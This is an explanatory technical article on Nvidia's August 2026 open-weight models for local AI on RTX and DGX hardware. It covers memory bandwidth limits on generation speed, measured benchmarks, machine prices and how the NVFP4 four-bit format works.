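# Nvidia's August 2026 open AI models and optimizations for RTX and DGX PCs

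## What Nvidia announced, and the machines the models run on

Local AI means running an AI model on the user's own computer instead of sending each request over the internet to a data centre. Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run most large AI models, sells GeForce RTX graphics cards for gaming PCs, RTX PRO cards for workstations, and two desktop systems for this purpose, the small DGX Spark and the much larger DGX Station. Through August 2026, Nvidia kept adding posts about new models and programs for this hardware to a single web page.

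The page presents ten models. Nvidia made two of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Cosmos 3 Edge. Seven other companies made the remaining eight, and Nvidia got those running, or running faster, on its own chips.

The two main reasons Nvidia gives for running models locally are that private files stay on the machine and that the user pays no fee for each request. But the model has to fit in the memory of one or a few desktop machines and still run fast enough to be useful. Most of the engineering behind the August posts deals with these memory and speed limits.

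### What a computer does when it runs a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets them so that, given some text, the model can predict what is likely to come next. A "30B" model has 30 billion parameters, which should all be in memory that the processor can reach quickly. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 30B model needs 60 GB, nearly twice what Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, can hold. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each number with fewer bits. At four bits each, the same model takes about 15 GB. As a rule of thumb, a four-bit model needs half as many gigabytes as it has billions of parameters, plus some extra memory to run.

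Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Vendors quote the speed of a local model in tokens per second. Cloud services usually charge by the token, which is why Nvidia keeps stressing that a local model has no per-token cost.

All ten models have open weights, meaning that their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them under a licence. Users can also fine-tune the models by training them a little further on their own examples. Nvidia's posts often call the whole field "open source", but an open-weight release need not include the training data or the training code. For its Nemotron models, Nvidia also publishes as much of the training data and technique as licensing permits. Alongside Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, it released a dataset it had used to train the model for coding.

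Two models of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, and it uses all of them for every token. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning also has 30 billion, but it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, whose parameters are divided into groups called experts. A small routing component picks a few experts for each token, and the parameters used for that token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so each token uses less than 5% of the model. An MoE model still takes up as much space as its full size requires, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must stay readily accessible.

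Different hardware limits determine how fast a computer reads a prompt and writes an answer. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the processor can handle thousands of its tokens together, and speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic it can do each second. The answer has to be generated one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor reads the active parameters from memory again and does little arithmetic with them, so speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the processor can read per second.

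Memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the model's parameters. A model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, compute two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The program stores these in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text, so a model that fits in memory at the start of a conversation can run out of room later. The longest text a model can take in at once is its context window, which is over 120,000 tokens for Muse Glimmer and one million for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

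Long texts matter because Nvidia aims most of the August releases at agents. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code runner. Each step adds text, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and the model has to take all of the text so far into account at the next step. An agent that runs all day also uses far more tokens than a person chatting with a model.

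The video models, by contrast, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps until a picture or a clip remains.

### The programs that load the models

A downloaded model is a file of numbers, so a separate program has to load it, pass it the user's text and turn its output into words or pictures. Nvidia's posts repeatedly mention five such programs.

llama.cpp is a free program that runs language models on almost any hardware, including PCs without a powerful graphics card. It reads files in a format called GGUF, which volunteers often prepare in several compressed sizes soon after a model comes out. Ollama and LM Studio both grew up around llama.cpp and make local models easier to use. Ollama fetches and starts a model with one typed command, while LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window and a catalogue of models. vLLM comes from the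 world of servers, and its strength is answering many requests at the same time. ComfyUI is for images and video: the user builds a workflow by connecting boxes on the screen, each of which does one step of the job.

A model's speed on a given card depends on the program running it and the version of the model, so a speed figure means little without those details. For example, Nvidia quotes a speed for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that was measured on an RTX 5090 with llama.cpp under Windows 11, using a particular four-bit version of the model.

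### The August announcements

Nvidia published six posts on the morning of 11 August. The first, at 6 a.m. Pacific time, introduced Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Nvidia designed it for systems of several models, in which a large model plans the job and Lightning carries out narrow, frequent tasks such as reviewing code, watching security alerts or answering questions about bills. A group of partners, the Nemotron Coalition, contributed datasets, testing methods and software. Nvidia claims that the model generates output up to four times as fast as others in its class and completes tasks 30% faster. For the task-completion claim, Nvidia's technical post names only one rival, Qwen3.6 35B.

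Nvidia also announced NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that developers build into an agent. It sends each of the agent's steps to whichever of several models best suits that step on quality, speed and cost. The models can be local or in the cloud, and can come from any company.

Two posts at eight o'clock covered the DGX Spark. Nvidia Sync, an application for Windows and macOS, gained a Cluster Assistant that joins two or more of the machines to run a model too large for one. After the user connects the cables, the software sets up the network, spreads the work across the machines and monitors their condition. Nvidia also promised a version of Chrome for the DGX Spark and a tool that shows how busy each machine is, both for later in the month.

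At nine o'clock Nvidia covered models from other companies. Meta released Muse Glimmer that day, a model for coding and for agents that run on one machine. Nvidia reported that it runs at over 200 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. LTX, a developer of video models, released LTX-2.5, which can edit existing footage and generate a sequence of shots with consistent characters, scenes and voices. Nvidia says its tuning makes LTX-2.5 up to 20% faster and cuts memory use by 40% on an RTX PRO 6000.

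The last post of the morning, a round-up of releases readers might have missed, accounted for six of the ten models, including Nvidia's own Cosmos 3 Edge. It also covered Unsloth Desktop, an open-source application released the day before, which Nvidia describes as the first desktop program that both trains and runs models locally.

On 14 August Nvidia announced support for Qwen3.8-27B, a coding model from Alibaba. It is the local companion to the larger Qwen3.8-Max and is sized to fit on a single graphics card. On 25 August Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Portable Computer, an agent application that connects to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. It ran first on the DGX Spark, using a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Perplexity had trained further, and support for GeForce RTX and RTX PRO cards was still to come. Users can switch to a cloud model for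 harder work.

*NVIDIA unveils Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for local agents* (Tarre, 2026), a news report of 13 August, gives speed comparisons for Wan-Animate-2, one of the video models, that don't match those on Nvidia's page. The numbers differ, and so does one of the graphics cards compared.

### Which models are Nvidia's own

Nvidia made Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Cosmos 3 Edge, NeMo Switchyard and the Sync software. Its contribution to everything else varies, so "Accelerated by Nvidia" can mean anything from months of joint work to the model simply running. For LTX-2.5, Nvidia contributed a version in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format, and changes to the software that generates the video. It had Qwen3.8-27B running on the day of release, but an NVFP4 version was still "coming soon". For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nvidia refers users to GGUF files that the community built.

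Nvidia was already doing this routinely before August. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Delivers Day-1 Support For DeepMind's DiffusionGemma Open Model* that Nvidia's RTX and DGX machines supported DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's open model that drafts blocks of text by diffusion, on the day it was released. Nvidia benefits commercially because any good open model that runs well on its hardware is a reason to buy that hardware, whoever made the model.

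The table lists the smallest Nvidia PC or desktop system that Nvidia names in its posts for each of the ten models. It leaves out Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other devices, which Nvidia also names for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B and Cosmos 3 Edge.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Purpose | Smallest PC or desktop system named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
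| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | 30 billion (MoE) | Frequent, specialised steps in agent work | RTX PC |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Nvidia | 4 billion | World model (predicts how a physical scene behaves) for robots, vehicles and vision | One DGX Spark |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion (dense) | Coding and local agents | One RTX 5090 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | Coding agents | One RTX 5090 |
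| LTX-2.5 | LTX | Not given | Generating and editing video | RTX card, type not specified |
| MiniMax-H3 | MiniMax | 33 billion | Video with stereo sound | Nvidia card, type not specified |
| Wan-Animate-2 | Alibaba | 14 billion | Transferring movement and expressions from a video to a still character | One RTX 5090 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | 118 billion | Coding tasks that last hours | One DGX Spark |
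| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 276 billion (12 billion active) | Reasoning over text, images and audio | Two DGX Sparks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 284 billion (13 billion active) | Coding and research agents | One DGX Station, or several DGX Sparks |

The rule of thumb for four-bit models explains most of the last column. Laguna S 2.1 needs about 59 GB, too much for the 32 GB of an RTX 5090 but well within the 128 GB of a DGX Spark. Inkling-Small needs about 138 GB, slightly too much for one DGX Spark but easily within the capacity of two. Cosmos 3 Edge is the exception, since it would take up only 8 GB even at 16 bits and fit on an ordinary gaming card. Nvidia probably names the DGX Spark because robotics developers are the likely users, so the column lists the hardware Nvidia recommends rather than the minimum that would work.

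Several of these models already have successors. In October Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, an open-weight model that transcribes speech, labels the speakers and translates. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) announced another batch of models for local agents on 1 December. The batch included Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is so large that Nvidia suggests running it on a cluster of eight DGX Sparks. By then, Perplexity's Portable Computer also had a Windows version.

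### The machines

The specifications below come from Nvidia's product pages, except for the RTX 5090's bandwidth. Prices are listed with their dates because they have changed a lot.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 (graphics card) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 at launch, January 2025 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (workstation card) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $16,000, August 2026 |
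| DGX Spark (small desktop computer) | 128 GB, or 64 GB since October 2026 | 273 GB/s | From $4,999 for 64 GB, October 2026 |
| DGX Station (large deskside computer) | 252 GB fast, plus 496 GB slower | 7,100 GB/s and 396 GB/s | None in Nvidia's datasheet |
| RTX Spark laptops | Up to 128 GB | Not on Nvidia's product page | From 13,999 ringgit at a Malaysian shop |
| RTX Spark compact desktops | Up to 128 GB | Not on Nvidia's product page | From 20,999 ringgit at the same shop |

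The first two rows are cards that go inside a PC, so the buyer also needs the rest of the computer. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 GB of memory on a 512-bit connection but doesn't give the bandwidth. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists a speed of 28 gigabits per second for each of the 512 lines, which works out to 1,792 GB/s (512 × 28 ÷ 8 bits per byte). According to Nvidia, the RTX PRO 6000 has the same bandwidth and three times the memory, so its main advantage for language models is that it can hold larger ones.

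The DGX Spark has more memory than either card, but that memory is slower. Its main processor and graphics processor share 128 GB of what Nvidia calls unified memory, and a model can occupy most of it. Nvidia gives the bandwidth as 273 GB/s, less than a sixth of either card's. A DGX Spark can therefore hold models that an RTX 5090 cannot, but the card should write answers much faster when a model fits on both. The DGX Spark is also much slower at arithmetic, which matters for reading prompts. Nvidia rates it at up to 1,000 trillion four-bit operations per second and the RTX PRO 6000 at 4,000 trillion. Both figures are theoretical peaks that assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero.

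The DGX Spark also uses far less power. It comes with a 240-watt power supply, while the graphics card alone can draw 575 watts in a PC with an RTX 5090 and 600 watts in one with an RTX PRO 6000.

A DGX Station is a deskside computer with hardware similar to a data centre's. It can draw 1,600 watts, and up to seven people can share it, each with a separate portion of the processor and its memory. Nvidia advertises 748 GB of memory, but its datasheet lists two kinds. The graphics processor has 252 GB that runs at 7.1 terabytes per second, and the main processor has 496 GB that is about eighteen times slower. At four-bit precision, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up roughly 142 GB and fits in the graphics processor's memory, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB and would not fit.

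Nvidia also slightly reduced the DGX Station's memory capacity and speed shortly before its 2026 GTC conference, according to ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware. The 2025 specification had 288 GB of fast memory at 8 terabytes per second. The new figures match a chip with seven of its eight memory stacks switched on, and ServeTheHome infers that Nvidia is using partly defective chips that would otherwise go to waste.

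### Prices and the autumn's new PCs

Memory has become expensive, and this has most affected machines sold mainly for having a lot of it. In June 2026 Nvidia raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000 to $13,250, 55% above the list price a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*). That implies an original price of about $8,550. The price has since risen to $16,000 (TechSpot, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*), nearly twice the original. TechSpot attributes the increases to a memory shortage caused by AI demand. The RTX 5090's $1,999 launch price predates these increases and is probably a poor guide to what a buyer would pay today.

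The same pressure led Nvidia to introduce a DGX Spark with 64 GB of memory, half the original amount, on 2 October, starting at $4,999. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) describes it as otherwise identical. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) presents it as a way to offer something affordable while Nvidia struggled to keep the machine anywhere near its original price. Laguna S 2.1, which Nvidia had promoted in August as a model for a single DGX Spark, takes about 59 GB in four bits. That leaves about 5 GB on the new version for the KV cache, the operating system and everything else, which is too little for the hours-long coding tasks that Poolside built the model to do.

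RTX Spark is a chip for Windows PCs that Nvidia (2026) announced with Microsoft on 1 June. It is a different product from the DGX Spark, though HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) describes it as fundamentally similar to the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, with different configurations and tuning for lower power. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) reported that laptops from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI were on sale by 28 October. Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on 18 November. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) says the desktops can run language models with 120 billion parameters, about the size of Laguna S 2.1.

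Not every RTX Spark machine can do that. Nvidia lists two versions of the laptop chip, and the lower-end one supports at most 64 GB of memory and has a smaller graphics processor. The laptop chips run at 45 to 80 watts and the desktop chip at 140 watts, so a desktop is likely to be faster under sustained load even with the same number of cores. Nvidia's page doesn't list memory bandwidth for any of them. The chip closely resembles the DGX Spark's and uses the same type of memory, so it's reasonable to guess that its bandwidth is similar, which would be far below a graphics card's.

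RTX Spark prices vary by manufacturer. emarque's *RTX Spark Laptops*, a Malaysian shop's catalogue, lists laptops from 13,999 ringgit and compact desktops from 20,999, or about $3,500 and $5,250 at four ringgit to the dollar. The cheapest configurations may well have less than the full 128 GB. At these prices, an RTX Spark desktop costs about as much as the reduced DGX Spark, so the choice between them depends largely on software. The DGX Spark runs Nvidia's DGX OS, while the RTX Spark runs Windows 11 and its games. Linux has been available for some RTX Spark machines since 1 December, but Delgado calls that support experimental.

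## Why memory bandwidth limits how fast a PC can write text

An RTX 5090 reads its memory more than six times as fast as a DGX Spark, and for a single user that ratio largely decides how fast each machine writes. Since it has to read every active parameter again for each token, the processor can't write more tokens per second than the number of times per second its memory can deliver those parameters:

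tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense 30B model at four bits takes up about 15 GB. The DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s therefore limits it to about 18 tokens per second (273 ÷ 15), and the RTX 5090's 1,792 GB/s limits that card to about 119 (1,792 ÷ 15). Doubling either chip's arithmetic power without changing its memory would not raise its limit.

An MoE model with 3 billion active parameters reads only about 1.5 GB from memory per token, so the ceilings are ten times as high, at 182 tokens per second on the DGX Spark and 1,195 on the RTX 5090. MoE models therefore suit the DGX Spark, whose memory is large but slow.

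Actual memory bandwidth is slightly lower than the rated figure. *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, cloudnathan5's notes for a compressed version of Meta's model, reports a read speed of about 1,633 GB/s on an RTX PRO 6000. That was about 9% below the card's rated bandwidth, even before any model ran.

A PC can exceed this ceiling with speculative decoding, which generates several tokens in each pass through the model. Bandwidth limits only the number of passes per second. The measurements below don't use speculative decoding unless noted.

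### Measured speeds on a DGX Spark

In *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, Morishige (2026) timed three dense models on release day for the Japanese software company Classmethod. They were Muse Glimmer, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B (the predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B) and Google's Gemma4-31B. Morishige later added Nvidia's MoE model in *I tried NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B-NVFP4*. All four ran in vLLM in four-bit versions and wrote answers of exactly 256 tokens.

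| Model | Active parameters | One request (tokens/s) | Eight requests, total | Eight requests, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3 billion | 79.59 | 331.97 | 43.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 12.41 | 84.75 | 10.96 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 11.67 | 88.61 | 11.31 |
| Gemma4-31B | 31 billion | 6.84 | 53.56 | 6.75 |

Nemotron wrote text 6.8 times as fast as Muse Glimmer for one user, although both have about 30 billion parameters. Morishige attributes most of the difference to Nemotron having only 3 billion active parameters, rather than to anything special about the model. Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of active parameters, reached about 76.7 tokens per second in an earlier test with somewhat different settings.

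Muse Glimmer's 11.67 tokens per second is well short of 18, but much of the gap comes from the size of its file, which is 25.42 GB instead of 15 GB. The file is larger because, as Morishige found, only the large matrices in the text part of the model are in four bits. The table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer and the image encoder all stay in 16 bits. While writing, the processor doesn't need the image encoder and looks up only one row of the table per token. It therefore reads roughly 19 GB per token, which lowers the ceiling to about 14 tokens per second. Muse Glimmer ran at about 80% of that ceiling.

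The uncompressed 16-bit model comes even closer to its ceiling, which is about 5 tokens per second on a DGX Spark. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a speed of 4.4 tokens per second. LMSYS develops SGLang, a program that serves models much as vLLM does.

Gemma's 6.84 is harder to explain by size, since Gemma has only slightly more parameters than Muse Glimmer. Speed evidently also depends on which four-bit version is used. *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports 10.6 tokens per second for a different four-bit version of the same model, nearly three times the 16-bit version's speed.

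Nemotron reached only 44% of its ceiling of 182 tokens per second. Its file is 21.58 GB for 30 billion parameters, which averages nearly six bits per parameter rather than four. If the active parameters have the same average, the processor reads about 2.2 GB per token and the ceiling drops to about 127 tokens per second. Nemotron's speed is still well below that, probably because each token requires some work regardless of how many parameters the processor reads.

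Muse Glimmer took about 86 milliseconds per token, and Nemotron took under 13. A few milliseconds of fixed work per token would hardly affect Muse Glimmer's total but would make up a large part of Nemotron's. Fixed work would take up an even larger share on an RTX 5090, because that card can read 1.5 GB in less than one millisecond.

Long texts also add to the reading, because the attention layers reread the KV cache for each new token. By Morishige's memory figures, a Muse Glimmer conversation of about 65,000 tokens has a cache of roughly 1.1 GB, so near the end the processor may have to read about 6% more per token. The increase is this small because three in four of Muse Glimmer's attention layers cover only the last 2,048 tokens. Models with more conventional attention slow down more. Tests with 256-token answers include little of this extra reading, so an agent deep into a long task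 will probably run slower than the table shows.

### One user and many users

With eight requests at once, Muse Glimmer wrote 88.61 tokens per second in total, 7.6 times as many as with one request, and each user lost only 3% of their speed. The processor reads a block of parameters once and uses it to compute the next token of all eight answers. This takes eight times as much arithmetic, but the chip has computing capacity to spare because it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

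Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense 30B model needs about 60 billion operations per token. The DGX Spark's peak without sparsity is about 500 trillion operations per second, enough in theory for over 8,000 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth limits a single user to 18, which leaves most of that compute unused. Actual throughput won't get near 8,000, because the requests' KV caches also need memory and bandwidth, and real programs never reach the peak rating. But total throughput can keep rising well beyond eight simultaneous requests.

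An MoE model benefits less from sharing. Nemotron's total speed rose only 4.2 times, and each user's speed fell by almost half, from 79.59 to 43.00. Each of its MoE layers has 128 selectable experts and uses six per token. With random selection, eight requests would need about 41 different experts per layer, so the processor has to read far more than for one request. All eight users still got several times the speed of a single user on any of the dense models.

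The program has to be able to combine the requests. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, another forum post, compares Ollama and vLLM running the coding model qwen3-coder-next. Ollama wrote 59.2 tokens per second for one request and 60.4 in total for eight, about what one would expect if it handled them one after another. vLLM's total rose from 74.8 to 289.0. vLLM uses a technique called continuous batching (vLLM, 2026). Older servers grouped requests by arrival time and ran each group in lockstep, so a five-token answer had to wait for one with hundreds of tokens. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave the group every time the model writes a token.

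For someone chatting with a model, only the single-user speed matters. The total speed matters when several people share a machine, or when an agent splits a job into parts and works on them in parallel.

### Nvidia's two speeds for Muse Glimmer

Nvidia has published two speeds for Muse Glimmer that differ by a factor of about a hundred. Its August page lists "over 200" tokens per second on an RTX 5090. The opening of an Nvidia technical post gives "20K tokens/sec on a single GPU" right after mentioning edge, desktop and workstation hardware. The post only later identifies the chip as a Blackwell Ultra, the data-centre processor that Nvidia also puts in the DGX Station, and connects the figure with "high concurrency".

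The 20,000 tokens per second must be a total over many requests. Without speculative decoding, a single answer at that speed would require reading 15 GB for each token, or 300 terabytes per second, more than forty times what the DGX Station's graphics processor can deliver. LMSYS measured about 92 tokens per second for one user on a B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, and 309 with speculative decoding. At 309 each, reaching 20,000 would take at least 65 simultaneous users, and the real number was probably much higher, since each user's speed drops as others join.

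Nvidia's figure of "over 200" tokens per second is believable for a single user, but it is above the RTX 5090's ceiling of 119, so it must include speculative decoding. Nvidia doesn't give its test settings. LMSYS got 63.9 tokens per second on that card without speculative decoding and 236.4 with it. For eight requests, the totals were 501 without it and 1,452 with it.

A single user gains surprisingly little from the B300, a data-centre chip, which wrote 309 tokens per second against 236 on a gaming card. Without speculative decoding, the B300 was slightly slower with the four-bit model than with the 16-bit one, at 84 tokens per second against 92. It can read 15 GB in about two milliseconds but took nearly twelve to write each token with the four-bit model, so something other than memory was limiting its speed.

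### What better software can recover

Most of the lost time comes from gaps between small programs called kernels. A graphics processor runs one kernel for each operation, such as multiplying by a matrix or rescaling the result, and a single token can take hundreds of them. Starting a kernel and loading its first data both take time. Stanford's Hazy Research group measured about 2.1 microseconds of idle time per launch on an H100, an older data-centre chip (*Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, 2025).

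If a model needs 500 kernels per token, launching them takes about one millisecond. That is short compared with the 55 milliseconds a dense 30B model on a DGX Spark needs to read its parameters, but longer than a model with 3 billion active parameters needs to read them on an RTX 5090. When the processor handles many requests together, it launches the kernels once for the whole group, so the requests share the launch time. A single request can't share it, which LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) gives as a reason why single-user speed is so hard to improve.

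CUDA graphs reduce the delay from launching kernels. The software records the sequence of kernels in advance and sends it to the graphics processor as one unit, so the main processor doesn't issue each step separately. Hazy Research found that this cut the idle time per launch from 2.1 to about 1.3 microseconds. Nvidia's *Optimizing llama.cpp AI Inference with CUDA Graphs* reports that CUDA graphs made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in llama.cpp up to 1.2 times as fast on an H100.

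Kernel fusion goes further by merging several operations into one kernel, so there are fewer launches and intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. am17an's *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* describes fusing operations such as the steps that pick an MoE model's experts, and running three independent calculations in the attention layers at the same time. On an RTX 5090, these changes sped up a Qwen3 model with 3 billion active parameters from 247 to 352 tokens per second, a gain of 43%. On the older RTX 4090, the gain was 37%. No single change contributed more than 10%.

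am17an also compared the result with a rough theoretical limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another MoE model, reached about 417 tokens per second out of a possible 520, or 80%, though the gains shrink as the text gets longer.

Programs don't always select the fastest kernel available. On an RTX PRO 6000, cloudnathan5 ran a four-bit version of Muse Glimmer at 54.3 tokens per second with the kernel that vLLM selected automatically. Forcing a different kernel raised the speed by 39%, to 75.7. This version reads 16.85 GB per token, so the measured bandwidth limits it to about 97 tokens per second. Changing the kernel raised the speed from 56% of that limit to 78%.

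The main processor can also slow down text generation. A language model outputs a list of probabilities, and the program must then pick a token from it. If the main processor picks the token, the graphics processor may have to wait. In January, Nvidia's *Open Source AI Tool Upgrades Speed Up LLM and Diffusion Models* (2026) listed moving this step to the graphics processor among the changes behind a 35% speed gain for MoE models in llama.cpp. gaugarg-nv (2026), a llama.cpp contributor, later moved part of the same step to the graphics processor for drafted tokens and saw a speed gain of about 8% on an RTX 5090.

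### The September 2026 updates

Nvidia announced a new round of improvements in September at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) reports a llama.cpp speedup of up to 1.9 times on an RTX 5090 and attributes it to kernel optimizations, better speculative decoding and faster prefill (reading the prompt). According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Local AI Gets Up to 1.9x Faster*, that figure is for Qwen3.6-35B, the MoE model, while the dense Qwen3.6-27B gained up to 50%.

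So the headline figure reflects more than writing speed. Digital Citizen calls the test "SpeedBench Coding 8K Throughput", which suggests prompts of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, faster prompt reading could account for a noticeable part of the improvement, so a user who asks short questions may see a smaller gain.

Nvidia doesn't break the gain down by technique. One clue is that the MoE model gained more than the dense model in September, the reverse of what happened in June. In the June round, Nvidia reported that llama.cpp had become up to 2 times as fast on the dense model, Qwen3.6-27B, and 1.6 times as fast on the MoE model, Qwen3.6-35B. Much of that came from multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, and a feature that lets one kernel start preparing before the previous one has finished.

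Speculative decoding tends to help dense models more, because checking several tokens at once makes an MoE model read more experts. Reducing fixed overhead tends to help MoE models more, because overhead takes up a larger share of the time when a model has few active parameters. Kernel work was therefore probably a large part of the September gain on Qwen3.6-35B, though two rounds of results are thin evidence. Multiplying the June and September figures would be a mistake, since neither Nvidia's text nor Digital Citizen's report establishes that the second round started where the first ended.

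The vLLM speedups were smaller, at 1.2 times on an RTX PRO 6000 and up to 1.4 times on linked DGX Sparks. Digital Citizen reports the 1.4 times figure for Qwen3.6-27B and a gain of about 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nvidia credits new attention kernels and other changes to the software underneath vLLM. It doesn't list speculative decoding or prompt reading for vLLM, so these gains seem more likely to come from recovering lost time, as described above.

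### How Apple and AMD machines compare

Apple and AMD also sell computers whose main and graphics processors share one large memory. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists memory bandwidth of up to 614 GB/s for the M5 Max chip and 1.2 TB/s for the M5 Ultra. AMD's newest chips of this kind have 273 GB/s, the same as the DGX Spark, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Ups Ante With 192GB Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 Chips*. The ceilings below assume four bits per parameter and no speculative decoding.

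| Chip or machine | Largest memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, dense 30B | Ceiling, 3B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max 300 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 17 | 171 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | 18 | 182 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 18 | 182 |
| Apple M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 41 | 409 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 80 | 800 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 | 1,195 |

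Measured speeds on the AMD chips fit the formula well. Coffie's *Benchmarking llama.cpp's brand-new MTP support on Strix Halo* reports 11.7 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B on a desktop with a chip from AMD's 300 series. Morishige's DGX Spark ran the same model at 12.41 tokens per second. The AMD machine has 6% less bandwidth and was 6% slower, although the close match is partly luck because the two tests used different programs and different four-bit versions of the model. AMD's 400 series can hold larger models, but ServeTheHome doesn't expect it to be noticeably faster.

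MacRumors lists the M5 Ultra version of Apple's Mac Studio from $5,499, with at least 96 GB of memory and more than four times the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth. Based on these specifications, the Mac should be much faster than the DGX Spark for one person who wants long answers from a dense model.

Bandwidth matters less when a machine serves many requests at once, and arithmetic and software matter more. LMSYS ran Muse Glimmer on a smaller Apple chip, the M5 Pro, which wrote 15.3 tokens per second for one user, compared with the DGX Spark's 12.1. With eight requests at once, the DGX Spark wrote 92 tokens per second in total and the M5 Pro wrote 52.6. Speculative decoding, which SGLang lacked on Apple machines, raised the DGX Spark's single-user speed to 36.4 tokens per second, more than twice the M5 Pro's.

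## How 4-bit number formats fit larger models into memory

Quantization saves memory and speeds up text generation, but it introduces rounding error because four bits can represent only 16 different values, while 16 bits can represent over 65,000.

### Rounding a row of numbers to four bits

NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, uses one bit for the sign and three for the size. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. That makes fifteen different values, because plus zero and minus zero are the same.

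A model's parameters rarely fall near these values, so the software divides a block of them by a common number, the scale. It then rounds each result to the nearest available value and stores the four-bit codes with the scale. When the model runs, the processor multiplies the values the codes represent by the scale to approximately recover the original parameters.

Suppose a block has six numbers, the largest of which is 2.25. The largest value the format can represent is 6, so the scale is 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375.

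| Original | Divided by 0.375 | Nearest available value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 6.00 | 6 | 2.25 | 0 |
| −0.80 | −2.13 | −2 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1.30 | −3.47 | −3 | −1.125 | 0.175 |
| 0.95 | 2.53 | 3 | 1.125 | 0.175 |

The average error is about 0.088. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nvidia used a method called Four Over Six, which also tries matching the largest number to 4 instead of 6 and keeps whichever scale gives the smaller error. In this example, matching to 4 gives a scale of 0.5625 and reduces the average error to about 0.066.

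One large number can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the row also contained 24, the scale would be 4, and four of the six original numbers would round to zero. NVFP4 therefore uses small blocks of 16 numbers and gives each block its own scale, so an outlier affects only the 15 other numbers in its block.

The scale is an 8-bit floating-point number, which covers only a limited range. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a second, 32-bit scale for each tensor (a table of numbers, such as one of the model's matrices), which brings the block scales into that range. Sharing an 8-bit scale among 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, for a total of 4.5 bits. The 32-bit scale adds almost nothing because a tensor can contain millions of numbers.

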